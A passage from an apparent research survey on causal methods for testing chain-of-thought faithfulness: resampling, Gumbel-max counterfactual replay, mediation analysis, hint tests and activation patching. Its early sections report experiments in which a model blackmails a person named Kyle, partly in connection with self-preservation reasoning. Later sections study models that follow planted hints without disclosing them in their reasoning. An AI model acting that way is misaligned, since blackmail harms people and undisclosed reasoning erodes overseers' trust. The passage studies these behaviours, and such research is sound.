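Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some insertions were off-policy, meaning text the model would probably not have written at that point. They wrote some of these by hand and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For on-policy insertions, they had the model write many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning.

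The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored it, acknowledged it or changed its plan. They repeated this part of the experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
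|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as on-policy ones did, so the model ignoring them can't fully explain their small effect on the outcome. The model may often have changed its plan for a line or two and then returned to the original. In mathematics, it ignored handwritten sentences less often than its own. Off-policy edits may understate the influence of text in some tasks, but these results don't show that they do so in general.

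### What else changes when researchers select by meaning

Sentences chosen because they express the same thing can still differ in other ways. One human-written expression of doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model itself wrote "However, that's speculative" just after considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Both express doubt, but the model's sentence also rejects a specific idea.

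On-policy sentences might therefore have a larger effect because they fit the surrounding argument better, not because the model wrote them. A handwritten sentence that rejected the same idea would be a fairer comparison.

Keeping only runs in which an idea never returns can cause a more serious problem, because whether it returns may depend on what the model has already decided. Suppose the model decides on blackmail in half of all runs, then mentions survival in 80% of those runs and 20% of the others, and that mentioning survival has no effect. Out of 100 runs, 10 blackmail runs and 40 others never mention it. The blackmail rate among these 50 runs is 20%, compared with 50% across all runs, so a sentence with no effect would seem to have a large one.

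The resilience procedure reduces this bias because it resamples only the text after the idea returns, instead of discarding the whole run. It keeps everything up to that point, including any decision the model has already made. Some bias can remain because runs in which the idea never goes away don't count towards the result. But this type of bias would usually create an apparent effect, so it is unlikely to explain the near-zero importance of self-preservation.

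Averaging over many runs can also separate a sentence's effect from its correlation with the answer. Macar and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model decide whether to interview job candidates. They collected 500 runs for each version of each résumé and resampled once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and calculated how much the rate of "yes" changed after each group. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Sentences noting that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate of "yes" by 5.9 percentage points.

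### Replaying the same luck

Resampling draws new random numbers each time, so it can't show what would have happened in the original run with the same luck. The Gumbel-max method attempts this by separating the model's probabilities from the randomness of the draw. Suppose the model gives each possible token t a probability $p_t$. The sampler draws a separate random number $U_t$ for every token and picks the token with the highest total:

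$$T = \arg\max_t \,\big(\log p_t + U_t\big)$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. A program can produce it by drawing a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log r). With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the model's behaviour over many runs doesn't change.

To ask what would have happened with different text, a researcher changes the text, lets the network compute new probabilities, and adds the noise from the original run to them. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator during that run so they can reproduce the noise.

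*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for sampling noise that could have produced an existing text. At each position, the method draws a total (log probability plus noise) for the token that was chosen, draws lower totals for all the others, and subtracts the log probabilities to get the noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of possible replays instead of one.

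Chatzi and colleagues tried replaying on a story about a captain named Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With new noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the old noise, it matched the original for longer, but the captain was reunited with her lost love at the end. A small change can therefore alter the ending even when the noise is the same.

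Each piece of noise is tied to a position in the text. If the changed text leads the model to write one extra word, every later piece of noise applies to a different part of the sentence than it did in the original run. The replay still uses the same random numbers, but it is less clear that this holds chance constant in any useful sense.

### The same two rates, different single runs

Suppose a model is about to answer "yes" or "no" in a single token, and an edit to its reasoning lowers the probability of "yes" from 70% to 60%. In one run, the model answered "yes", and someone wants to know whether the edit would have changed that answer.

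Under the Gumbel-max method, only the difference between the two noise values matters. The model originally answers "yes" if $U_{\text{no}} - U_{\text{yes}}$ is below log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. After the edit, the difference must be below log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference falls between these limits in 10% of runs, and those runs flip from "yes" to "no". Since 70% of runs originally ended in "yes", one in seven of them flips. No run changes from "no" to "yes".

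Other ways of drawing the token give the same two rates. The sampler might use new noise after the edit, making the original draw irrelevant. Or it might use the same random number r, between 0 and 1, in both cases, and output "yes" before the edit if r is below 0.7 and after the edit if r is above 0.4. That would be an odd sampler, but its probabilities are correct. The table shows what would happen to 100 runs in each case.

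| Assumption about the noise | Yes, still yes | Yes, becomes no | No, becomes yes | No, still no | Share of "yes" runs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 1/7 |
| New noise | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 2/5 |
| Range reversed after the edit | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 4/7 |

In every row, 70 runs end in "yes" before the edit and 60 after it. At least 10 of the 70 must flip to "no" because the total falls by 10, and at most 40 can because only 40 runs end in "no" after the edit. The share of the 70 that flips could therefore be anywhere from 1/7 to 4/7, and more runs can't narrow that range. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both acknowledge that the model's probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened in a given run.

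### Which assumption to make

The main argument for Gumbel noise is its counterfactual stability, which means that a replay can switch from one token to another only if the edit made the new token more likely relative to the old one. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the original run produced "A" when its probability was 60%. If an edit raises that probability to 70%, the replay still produces "A". With two answers, no run can change in the direction opposite to the overall trend, which is enough to fix the share at 1/7.

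Ravfogel and colleagues also appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the person picks the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses among three or more tokens this way, using its usual scores and drawing each token's noise from the same distribution, that distribution must be Gumbel. But nothing in the model's output shows that it chooses this way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice of method as an appeal to precedent and note that other methods are stable too.

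Beckers objects that stability is an added preference for outcomes close to the original, useful for some purposes but not for others. Someone looking for a change that would have altered the output doesn't want a method that favours keeping it the same. The purpose in *Gumbel Machine* (2026) is to produce a version of a student's text that would earn a different score but still resemble the original. Its method replays the old noise, with an adjustable setting for how strongly that noise counts.

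Beckers's own view is that each draw is a new random event. If we apply it to an edited prefix as well as to a changed prompt, we get the 2/5 in the table.

He also considers treating the software's random numbers as the output of a deterministic program. The question then has a definite answer, which someone with the original settings could find by rerunning the program with the edited text. But that answer could depend on details irrelevant to the reasoning. In one common sampling method, for example, it depends on the order in which the software lists the tokens.

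Stability can also preserve the token an agent chose when the meaning of that choice has changed. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In an alternative scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its original choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues propose carrying over the meaning of the choice, such as caution or courage, instead of the token. That seems more sensible here, but someone then has to decide which aspects of the meaning to carry over.

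### When the rates are enough

For some edits, the choice of assumption hardly matters. If an edit changes the probability of "yes" from p to q, the share of "yes" runs that flip must lie between these limits:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p - q)}{p} \;\le\; \text{share that flips} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\; 1 - q)}{p}$$

An edit that lowers the rate of "yes" from 90% to 10% must flip at least eight in nine of the "yes" runs, whatever the noise. We can therefore be fairly confident that the edit would have changed the answer in any one of those runs. These limits also apply when the model writes more text before answering, as long as p and q are the rates of the final answer. The Gumbel-max method gives exactly the lower limit only when the answer is a single draw between two options, because a longer replay can flip runs in both directions.

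When an edit has no average effect, its effect on individual runs is much less certain. If a model blackmails Kyle in 70% of runs both with and without a sentence about survival, the sentence could have made no difference in any run, or it could have made the difference in up to three in seven of the runs that ended in blackmail.

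## Influence through the text and influence around it

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and the remark "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the model writes some reasoning and answers B. The remark may have led the model to write an argument for B, which then produced the answer. It could also have affected the answer through the hidden states, regardless of the reasoning text. Mediation analysis measures how much of an influence occurs through each route. Here the reasoning text is the mediator, the variable through which the remark may act.

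### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill could raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly, so a trial that only compared women who took the pill with women who didn't might find no difference in risk.

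A researcher can isolate the direct effect of a hint by keeping the model's earlier text the same and comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. This gives a controlled direct effect, which may differ from one text to another. The same approach can't isolate the indirect effect, because no choice of text stops the hint from affecting the answer directly.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, instead let the mediator take whatever value it would have had without the exposure, or with it. They called the resulting effects "pure", and Pearl later renamed them "natural". Let $C_1$ be the text the model would write with the hint and $C_0$ the text it would write without it. Let $Y(h, c)$ be 1 if the model answers B and 0 if it doesn't, where $h$ is 1 or 0 for hint or no hint and $c$ is the text. Averaging over runs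 gives three effects:

$$\text{Total} = E[Y(1, C_1)] - E[Y(0, C_0)]$$

$$\text{Natural direct} = E[Y(1, C_0)] - E[Y(0, C_0)]$$

$$\text{Natural indirect} = E[Y(0, C_1)] - E[Y(0, C_0)]$$

The total effect is the difference between ordinary runs with and without the hint. To measure the natural direct effect, the researcher adds the hint but keeps the text the model would have written without it. To measure the natural indirect effect, the researcher leaves out the hint but supplies the text the model would have written with it.

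### A worked example

Suppose the model writes text supporting B with probability 0.8 when it sees the hint and 0.2 when it doesn't. Its chance of answering B depends on both the hint and the text:

| | No text supporting B | Text supporting B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Hint | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Without the hint, the model answers B with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. With it, the probability is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. The total effect is the difference, 0.58.

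The direct effect is the change in the chance of B when the prompt includes the hint but the text is what the model writes without it. The chance of B is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50, which is 0.28 above the starting point of 0.22. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt has no hint but the text is what the model writes when hinted. The chance of B is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58, which is 0.36 above the starting point.

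The two parts add up to 0.64, which is 0.06 more than the total, because the effects of the hint and the text partly overlap. Text supporting B raises the chance of answering B by 0.6 without the hint but by only 0.5 with it. The indirect effect is calculated with the 0.6, although the text adds only 0.5 in a real hinted run. The hint raises the chance of text supporting B by 0.6, so the overcount is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Pearl proves that the parts always sum to the total in linear models, where the effect of the text doesn't depend on the hint.

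A different convention makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here too. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) measures the indirect effect with the exposure (here, the hint) present throughout. In the example, the indirect effect is then 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and the total is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. One could just as well keep the indirect effect of 0.36 and measure the direct effect using the text from hinted runs, which gives 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The share of the hint's influence that passes through the text is 52% under the first convention and 62% under the second.

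### The assumptions, and why models suit them

When the text has no hidden common causes with the hint or the answer, observed frequencies are enough to calculate both effects:

$$\text{Natural direct} = \sum_c \big[P(B \mid 1, c) - P(B \mid 0, c)\big]\,P(c \mid 0)$$

$$\text{Natural indirect} = \sum_c P(B \mid 0, c)\,\big[P(c \mid 1) - P(c \mid 0)\big]$$

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four conditions that Pearl's method needs. Three of them rule out unmeasured common causes of the hint and the text, of the hint and the answer, and of the text and the answer. The fourth is that the text the model would write without the hint is independent of the answer it would give with the hint and any given text. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links two situations that can't both occur.

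In medicine the cross-world assumption is controversial. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) explains that no experiment on the exposure and the mediator can test it, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. Robins and Greenland had shown that even giving each person both treatments in turn doesn't separate the direct and indirect effects. They noted that the direct effect could be observed if each subject were returned to their earlier state, which is impossible if, for example, the subject has died.

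With a language model, a researcher can easily run the model without the hint, save its text, add the hint to the original question, and paste the saved text in. The two runs use independent random draws, so the cross-world condition holds for a single question. If the researcher pools different questions, their difficulty can again act as a common cause, so each text must stay paired with its own question.

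Pasting the reasoning text into a new prompt copies the words but not the hidden states, which the network recomputes from the new prompt. If the original run had stored information about the hint in the hidden states at the positions of the reasoning text, that information is lost and its influence counts as direct. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) instead measures mediation by the hidden states at those positions.

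### Which structures models approximate

In 2024 Bao and colleagues tested which of their four causal structures best described GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on six tasks in arithmetic and logic. They tested whether the text affected the answer by replacing numbers in the text with random ones or negating the last third of its statements. They also supplied a correct worked solution where they had one. To test whether the instruction affected the answer directly, they kept the text the same and either reworded the instruction or suggested a wrong answer. They drew an arrow wherever accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount.

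On school mathematics, random numbers in the reasoning cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a suggested wrong answer had no effect. On addition, random numbers had little effect, but the suggestion cut accuracy from 78% to 23%. Its ordinary mistakes fit this pattern, since more than 60% of its faulty reasoning on addition led to a correct answer, compared with none on school mathematics.

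Fu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with more models, including five reasoning models, which write a long passage of thinking before a shorter solution. The table gives the number of model-task pairs in each class.

| Structure | Four models, 2024 | Five ordinary models, 2025 | Five reasoning models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (only the text affects the answer) | 4 | 9 | 19 |
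| Common cause (only the instruction does) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Full connection (both do) | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Isolation (neither does) | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The individual labels are not very stable. The 2025 study includes all four models from 2024 on the same six tasks, and 7 of the 24 model-task pairs changed class, perhaps because the later study used fewer kinds of intervention. The labels also depend on sample size. In the 2024 GPT-3.5 results, suggesting a wrong answer led to a significant fall of 1.7 points on a logic task with 600 questions, but a fall of 2.5 points on one with 204 questions was not significant.

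Fu and colleagues credit the better results of reasoning models to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers a program can check. The two models with the most of this training, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each showed a causal chain on five of six tasks. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output showed one on only three tasks, the same as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the reasoning matter causally.

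It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is part of the causal chain leading to its answer. On multiplication, putting random content into its short solution cut accuracy from 99% to 65%, but doing the same to the long thinking before it left accuracy at 98.8%. The researchers kept the short solution fixed when they changed the thinking, so they measured only the thinking's direct effect on the answer. The thinking may still have influenced the answer by shaping the solution.

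### Reasoning steps as the mediator

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to twelve models by changing the question. In one example, the original question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Poseidon and Vulcan represent different things according to the reasoning for the original question, while Poseidon and Neptune share a role according to the reasoning for the altered one.

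Their indirect effect is the fall in accuracy when the model gets the original question with the reasoning for the altered one. Their direct effect is the fall when it gets the altered question with the original reasoning. The table shows both, in percentage points, for the two models tested on their own reasoning.

| Task | ChatGPT: indirect | ChatGPT: direct | GPT-4: indirect | GPT-4: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
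| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

They conclude that models don't reliably use their reasoning steps, and report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they altered the reasoning. In mathematics, GPT-4 tended to treat the swapped steps as mistakes and then write correct ones. Like the corrected errors in editing tests, this is weak evidence that GPT-4 ignores the steps it writes for the right problem.

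The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When ChatGPT received GPT-4's reasoning instead of its own, the effect fell from 15.3 points to 2.6 on common sense and from 21.1 to 4.6 on causal understanding, but hardly changed in mathematics. Testing only with GPT-4's reasoning would have made ChatGPT's own reasoning appear to do very little on the first two tasks.

Paul and colleagues also found that the indirect effect shrinks as mathematics problems need more steps. For ChatGPT it was about 66 points on two-step problems and 25 on seven-step ones. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful. But accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, so if the longer problems were also harder, the largest possible effect on them was smaller.

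### Hints that the text never mentions

Many claims that reasoning is unfaithful come from a simpler test. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

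This tests whether the text reports an influence, not whether the influence passes through the text. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to write "option B fits the dates best", and that sentence leads it to answer B. The text helps cause the answer but doesn't mention the remark. Conversely, a model could write that it is following the professor even though it would have answered B whatever it wrote.

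In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured how much a chain of thought influences the answer when it doesn't mention the hint. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, using three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking an option. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, a second language model acting as judge found no mention of the hint. They then calculated the hint's natural direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer.

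With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every model and question set. It was larger than the direct effect for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets, and smaller for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two sets. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares hint. The researchers suggest that metadata reveals the answer directly, so the model relies less on written reasoning to reach it.

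A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with metadata hints, meaning that the text it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. The hint and the text seem to have had opposite effects on the answer, much as the pill could raise the risk of thrombosis by one route and lower it by another.

A weakness of this study is its judge, which identified only 31% of the texts that human labelers marked as mentioning a hint. Some of the texts counted as not mentioning a hint therefore did mention one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. Another limitation is that a positive indirect effect could mean only that the model copied an answer from the last line of its text.

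The transplant experiment in *Thought Branches* helps with the copying problem because it tests the text one sentence at a time. Macar and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on exam questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and found 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They added its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on to a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

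The more of the text Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible, so the model was not just copying a stated conclusion. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

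The experiment is good evidence that text that doesn't mention the hint can make the hinted answer more likely, even when the text is moved to a prompt without the hint. It is weaker evidence that the hint gave the text this effect. The researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and text from an unhinted run that ended in the same answer would probably also have raised that answer's rate. Moving a random sample of the hinted texts, whatever their answers, would give the natural indirect effect. Comparing the chosen texts with unhinted ones that ended in the same answer would show whether the gradual climb is specific to hints.

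### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Hint tests only detect influences that a researcher has thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose three criteria that apply to any prompt P, reasoning text C and answer A:

- **Sufficiency:** the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** given the text, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
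- **Necessity:** changing the text changes the answer.

A text can meet one criterion without meeting the others. For example, text that ends "so the answer is B" meets the sufficiency criterion even if the model got B directly from the prompt. Necessity is the only criterion that requires an intervention to test.

Text can also be nearly complete when the prompt has a large direct effect. In the worked example, suppose half the prompts contain the hint. An observer who has seen neither the prompt nor the text has about 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will answer B. Knowing whether the text supports B lowers this to 0.61 bits, and also knowing whether the prompt contains the hint lowers it only to 0.56. Yet the hint's direct effect is 0.28, nearly half its total effect. The hint adds little information beyond the text because the hint and the supporting text usually occur together.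 Granger's test for causation can fail for the same reason.

Jia and colleagues measure completeness by blocking the answer's attention to the prompt and recording how much the answer's probabilities change. They measure necessity by blocking its attention to the text instead. They also use gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in the input at each token would affect the answer.

They checked these measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%, so the researchers treated Qwen as more faithful. The gradient measures and the measure of sufficiency were consistent with this ranking. But blocking the text changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, and the researchers concluded that blocking is an unreliable measure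 of necessity. They also found that the blocking measure of completeness is hard to interpret when a model is nearly certain of its answer.

The necessity result has another possible explanation. Qwen may mention hints more often and still depend less on its text. The hint stays in the prompt when the researchers block the text, so a model that follows hints readily can give the same answer without its reasoning. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time.

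Blocking and pasting tests also differ in how they classify information in the hidden states. When the researchers stop the answer from attending to the prompt, the hidden states at the text positions still contain information from the prompt. The blocking test counts this as influence through the text, whereas a pasting test would count it as direct influence from the prompt. The same model could appear to rely on its text in one test and bypass it in the other.

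### Mixed inputs and the choice of comparison

Pasting tests combine a prompt with text that the model wrote for a different prompt. To measure the direct effect of the professor's remark, for example, a researcher may have to give the model a remark in favour of B followed by an argument for C that doesn't address it. If the remark had been in the prompt when the model wrote the argument, the model might have addressed it early on. Given this combination, the model may continue as if it had overlooked the remark and give it extra weight.

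This problem is easy to miss in the worked example because one hinted run in five contains no text supporting B. Many different passages fit that description, though, and a particular one from an unhinted run might be very unlikely in a hinted run. Researchers can check by calculating the probability the model assigns to the borrowed text under the new prompt. The problem is probably worse when the text is an argument about Neptune and the question is about Vulcan than when only a hint is missing. Using only text that doesn't mention the hint avoids references to a professor who is no longer in the prompt, but the results then don't cover reasoning that mentions the hint.

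The size of each effect also depends on the comparison. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because it is calculated with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin is instead fixed at an ordinary dose, the treatment works. The same could happen with a hint if the model wrote that two options were close only when it had seen the hint, and the hint swayed the model only after it had written this.

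Researchers must also choose what to compare the hint with. If they compare "a professor thinks the answer is B" with no hint, the measured effect includes anything a professor's opinion does in general, such as making the model reconsider less often. Comparing it with a remark that favours C should cancel out much of that general effect, leaving mainly the effect of naming B instead of C.

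## Replacing internal states where the text was written

In activation patching, a researcher keeps the reasoning text the same but replaces the hidden states at chosen positions and layers with hidden states from another run, then checks whether the answer changes. This can reveal where in the network a written step affects later text. Editing the text can't reveal this, because changing a word changes every hidden state that depends on it.

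### Two runs and a replacement

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves one of the model's internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. If the model now writes "Paris", the part of the network that produced the saved state probably helps the model recall where a landmark is.

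The same procedure works on 17 × 24:

1. The model processes its own text, "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". This is the clean run.
2. The model processes the same text with 78 in place of 68, and the software saves the hidden state at the 78 after a chosen layer ℓ.
3. The model processes the clean text again. At the position of the 68, the software overwrites the hidden state after layer ℓ with the saved one.
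4. The model writes on from there, and the researcher records its answer.

With $i$ for the position and a tilde for the saved state, the replacement is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}$$

The text still contains 68, and later positions access it through the keys and values at its position. Above layer ℓ, these are now computed from the state for 78, while at layer ℓ and below they still come from 68. An answer of 418 therefore means that the model took the number from above layer ℓ. An answer of 408 could mean that it took the number from layer ℓ or below, or that it never used the number, so researchers usually repeat the patch at several layers.

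Researchers also need control patches, because overwriting any hidden state might disrupt the model. One control puts the saved state at a random position, and another puts random numbers of the same overall size at the correct position. Researchers can measure how much a patch changes the probability of an answer, which detects effects too small to change the answer itself.

### Restoring an answer and disrupting one

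Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching states from a working run into a broken one tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while overwriting them in the working run with states from the broken one tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

Disrupting internal states and restoring them can give different results. In one example, a small circuit responds to the words "Nobel Peace". An attention component carries information about "Nobel" forward, and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Disrupting either word, the attention component or the neuron breaks the circuit, so all four are necessary. Restoring them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring any other part alone still leaves the circuit without something it needs.

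In the multiplication example, a researcher can test disruption by putting the state from the 78 into the clean run, or restoration by putting the state from the 68 into a run whose text contains 78. If the second patch brings back 408, the state at the 68 is sufficient to produce that answer, but the clean run might have reached 408 without it. Joshi and colleagues argue that, in general, a successful patch identifies one way to control the output, and other paths through the network may work just as well. They recommend testing in both directions.

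### Patching a stated step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the steps that a model had written itself. They gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, lists of facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and asked it to follow a chain of two to six facts. The names were invented, so the model couldn't know the answers from its training. It had to write each intermediate name on its own line, beginning "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on.

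For every step, they made a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name. The original prompt also contained facts about this other name, so following the chain from it gave a definite new answer, the target. They saved the hidden states where the model wrote the other name in the second run, put them where it had written the original name in the first run, and let it continue.

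| What the researchers did to Qwen3-4B | Answers that flipped to target |
|---|---|
| Patched the stated step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patched the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patched the same states into a random position at layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Patched the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edited the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patched after the model had given its answer | 0% |

The difference between 76.9% and 11.3% is good evidence that the later text depended on the internal states at these positions, and that the patch did more than disturb the model. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of the model's 36, presumably because later positions had already received the information. A researcher who patched only layer 25 would have found no effect and might have wrongly concluded that the step didn't matter.

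On the same items, text edits flipped 111 answers that patches didn't, while patches flipped only 14 that edits didn't. The gap in flip rates was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on the reasoning, but patching may understate it. An edit changes the step at every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name readable in the layers below. Even patching the fact in the prompt, which the model presumably needed, flipped only 83% of answers, so some of the patches' failures to flip an answer probably come from the method.

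A 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family was less responsive. Patching its steps flipped 54.8% of answers overall. The rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The researchers take this to mean that the smaller model's written steps become narration as problems get longer.

Another explanation is that the smaller model used the patched steps and then made mistakes. After a patch at the first of six steps, the model reaches the target only if it gets all the remaining lookups right. Without any patches, it produced a correct answer in the right format on 120 of the 250 problems, compared with 224 for the larger model. Its text-edit score was 9 to 19 points above its patching score at every length, so the text-edit score must also have fallen by nearly 30 points between two and six steps, as would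 happen if later mistakes lowered both scores.

### Scores close to zero

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore got very different results, including for the same 4-billion-parameter model. They compared a prompt that had some reasoning material before the answer with a shorter prompt that had none. They patched hidden states from the shorter prompt into the longer one at the positions of the reasoning and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Their score at each layer is

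$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{text}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{text}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall from one kind of patch. CMI stands for "CoT mediation index". If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 0.6 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. They set the score to zero when both falls are tiny.

On 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the models' average scores ranged from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a Phi model. Ten TruthfulQA questions each received two scores, one for a true answer and one for a popular myth. Of these 20 scores, 17 were exactly zero and none reached 0.01. On 20 school mathematics problems, an older chat model's scores ranged from zero, on five problems, to 0.868.

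The near-zero scores are weak evidence that models ignore their reasoning, because the models wrote no reasoning of their own in these tests. On TruthfulQA, the only reasoning material was the phrase "Let's think step by step". On StrategyQA, the prompt could also include facts and sub-questions from the data set. The mathematics prompts contained worked reasoning from the data set, and most scores there were well above zero.

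The method can also give a score of zero when the text does affect the answer. The researchers patched between the same position numbers in both prompts, although the prompts had different lengths. In the shorter prompt, the answer comes right after the question, so a patch may have carried hidden states from the answer itself into the longer prompt. That would tend to raise the answer's probability, and the score counts a rise as zero.

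The control patches can have a similar effect because they include positions in the question. Suppose patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 2 and patching parts of the question lowers it by 3. The score is then zero, although the reasoning made a difference.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score at one layer doesn't necessarily mean the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, because information from the text may have reached later positions at lower layers. That fits the lookup study, where the effect faded with depth. But it can't explain why Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer. The prompts and the position matching seem more likely causes.

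### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Patching can also test what a reasoning state contains, regardless of how the original run used it. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with one to give only the answer. They then took the hidden state of a single token from the step-by-step reasoning, put it at the last position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

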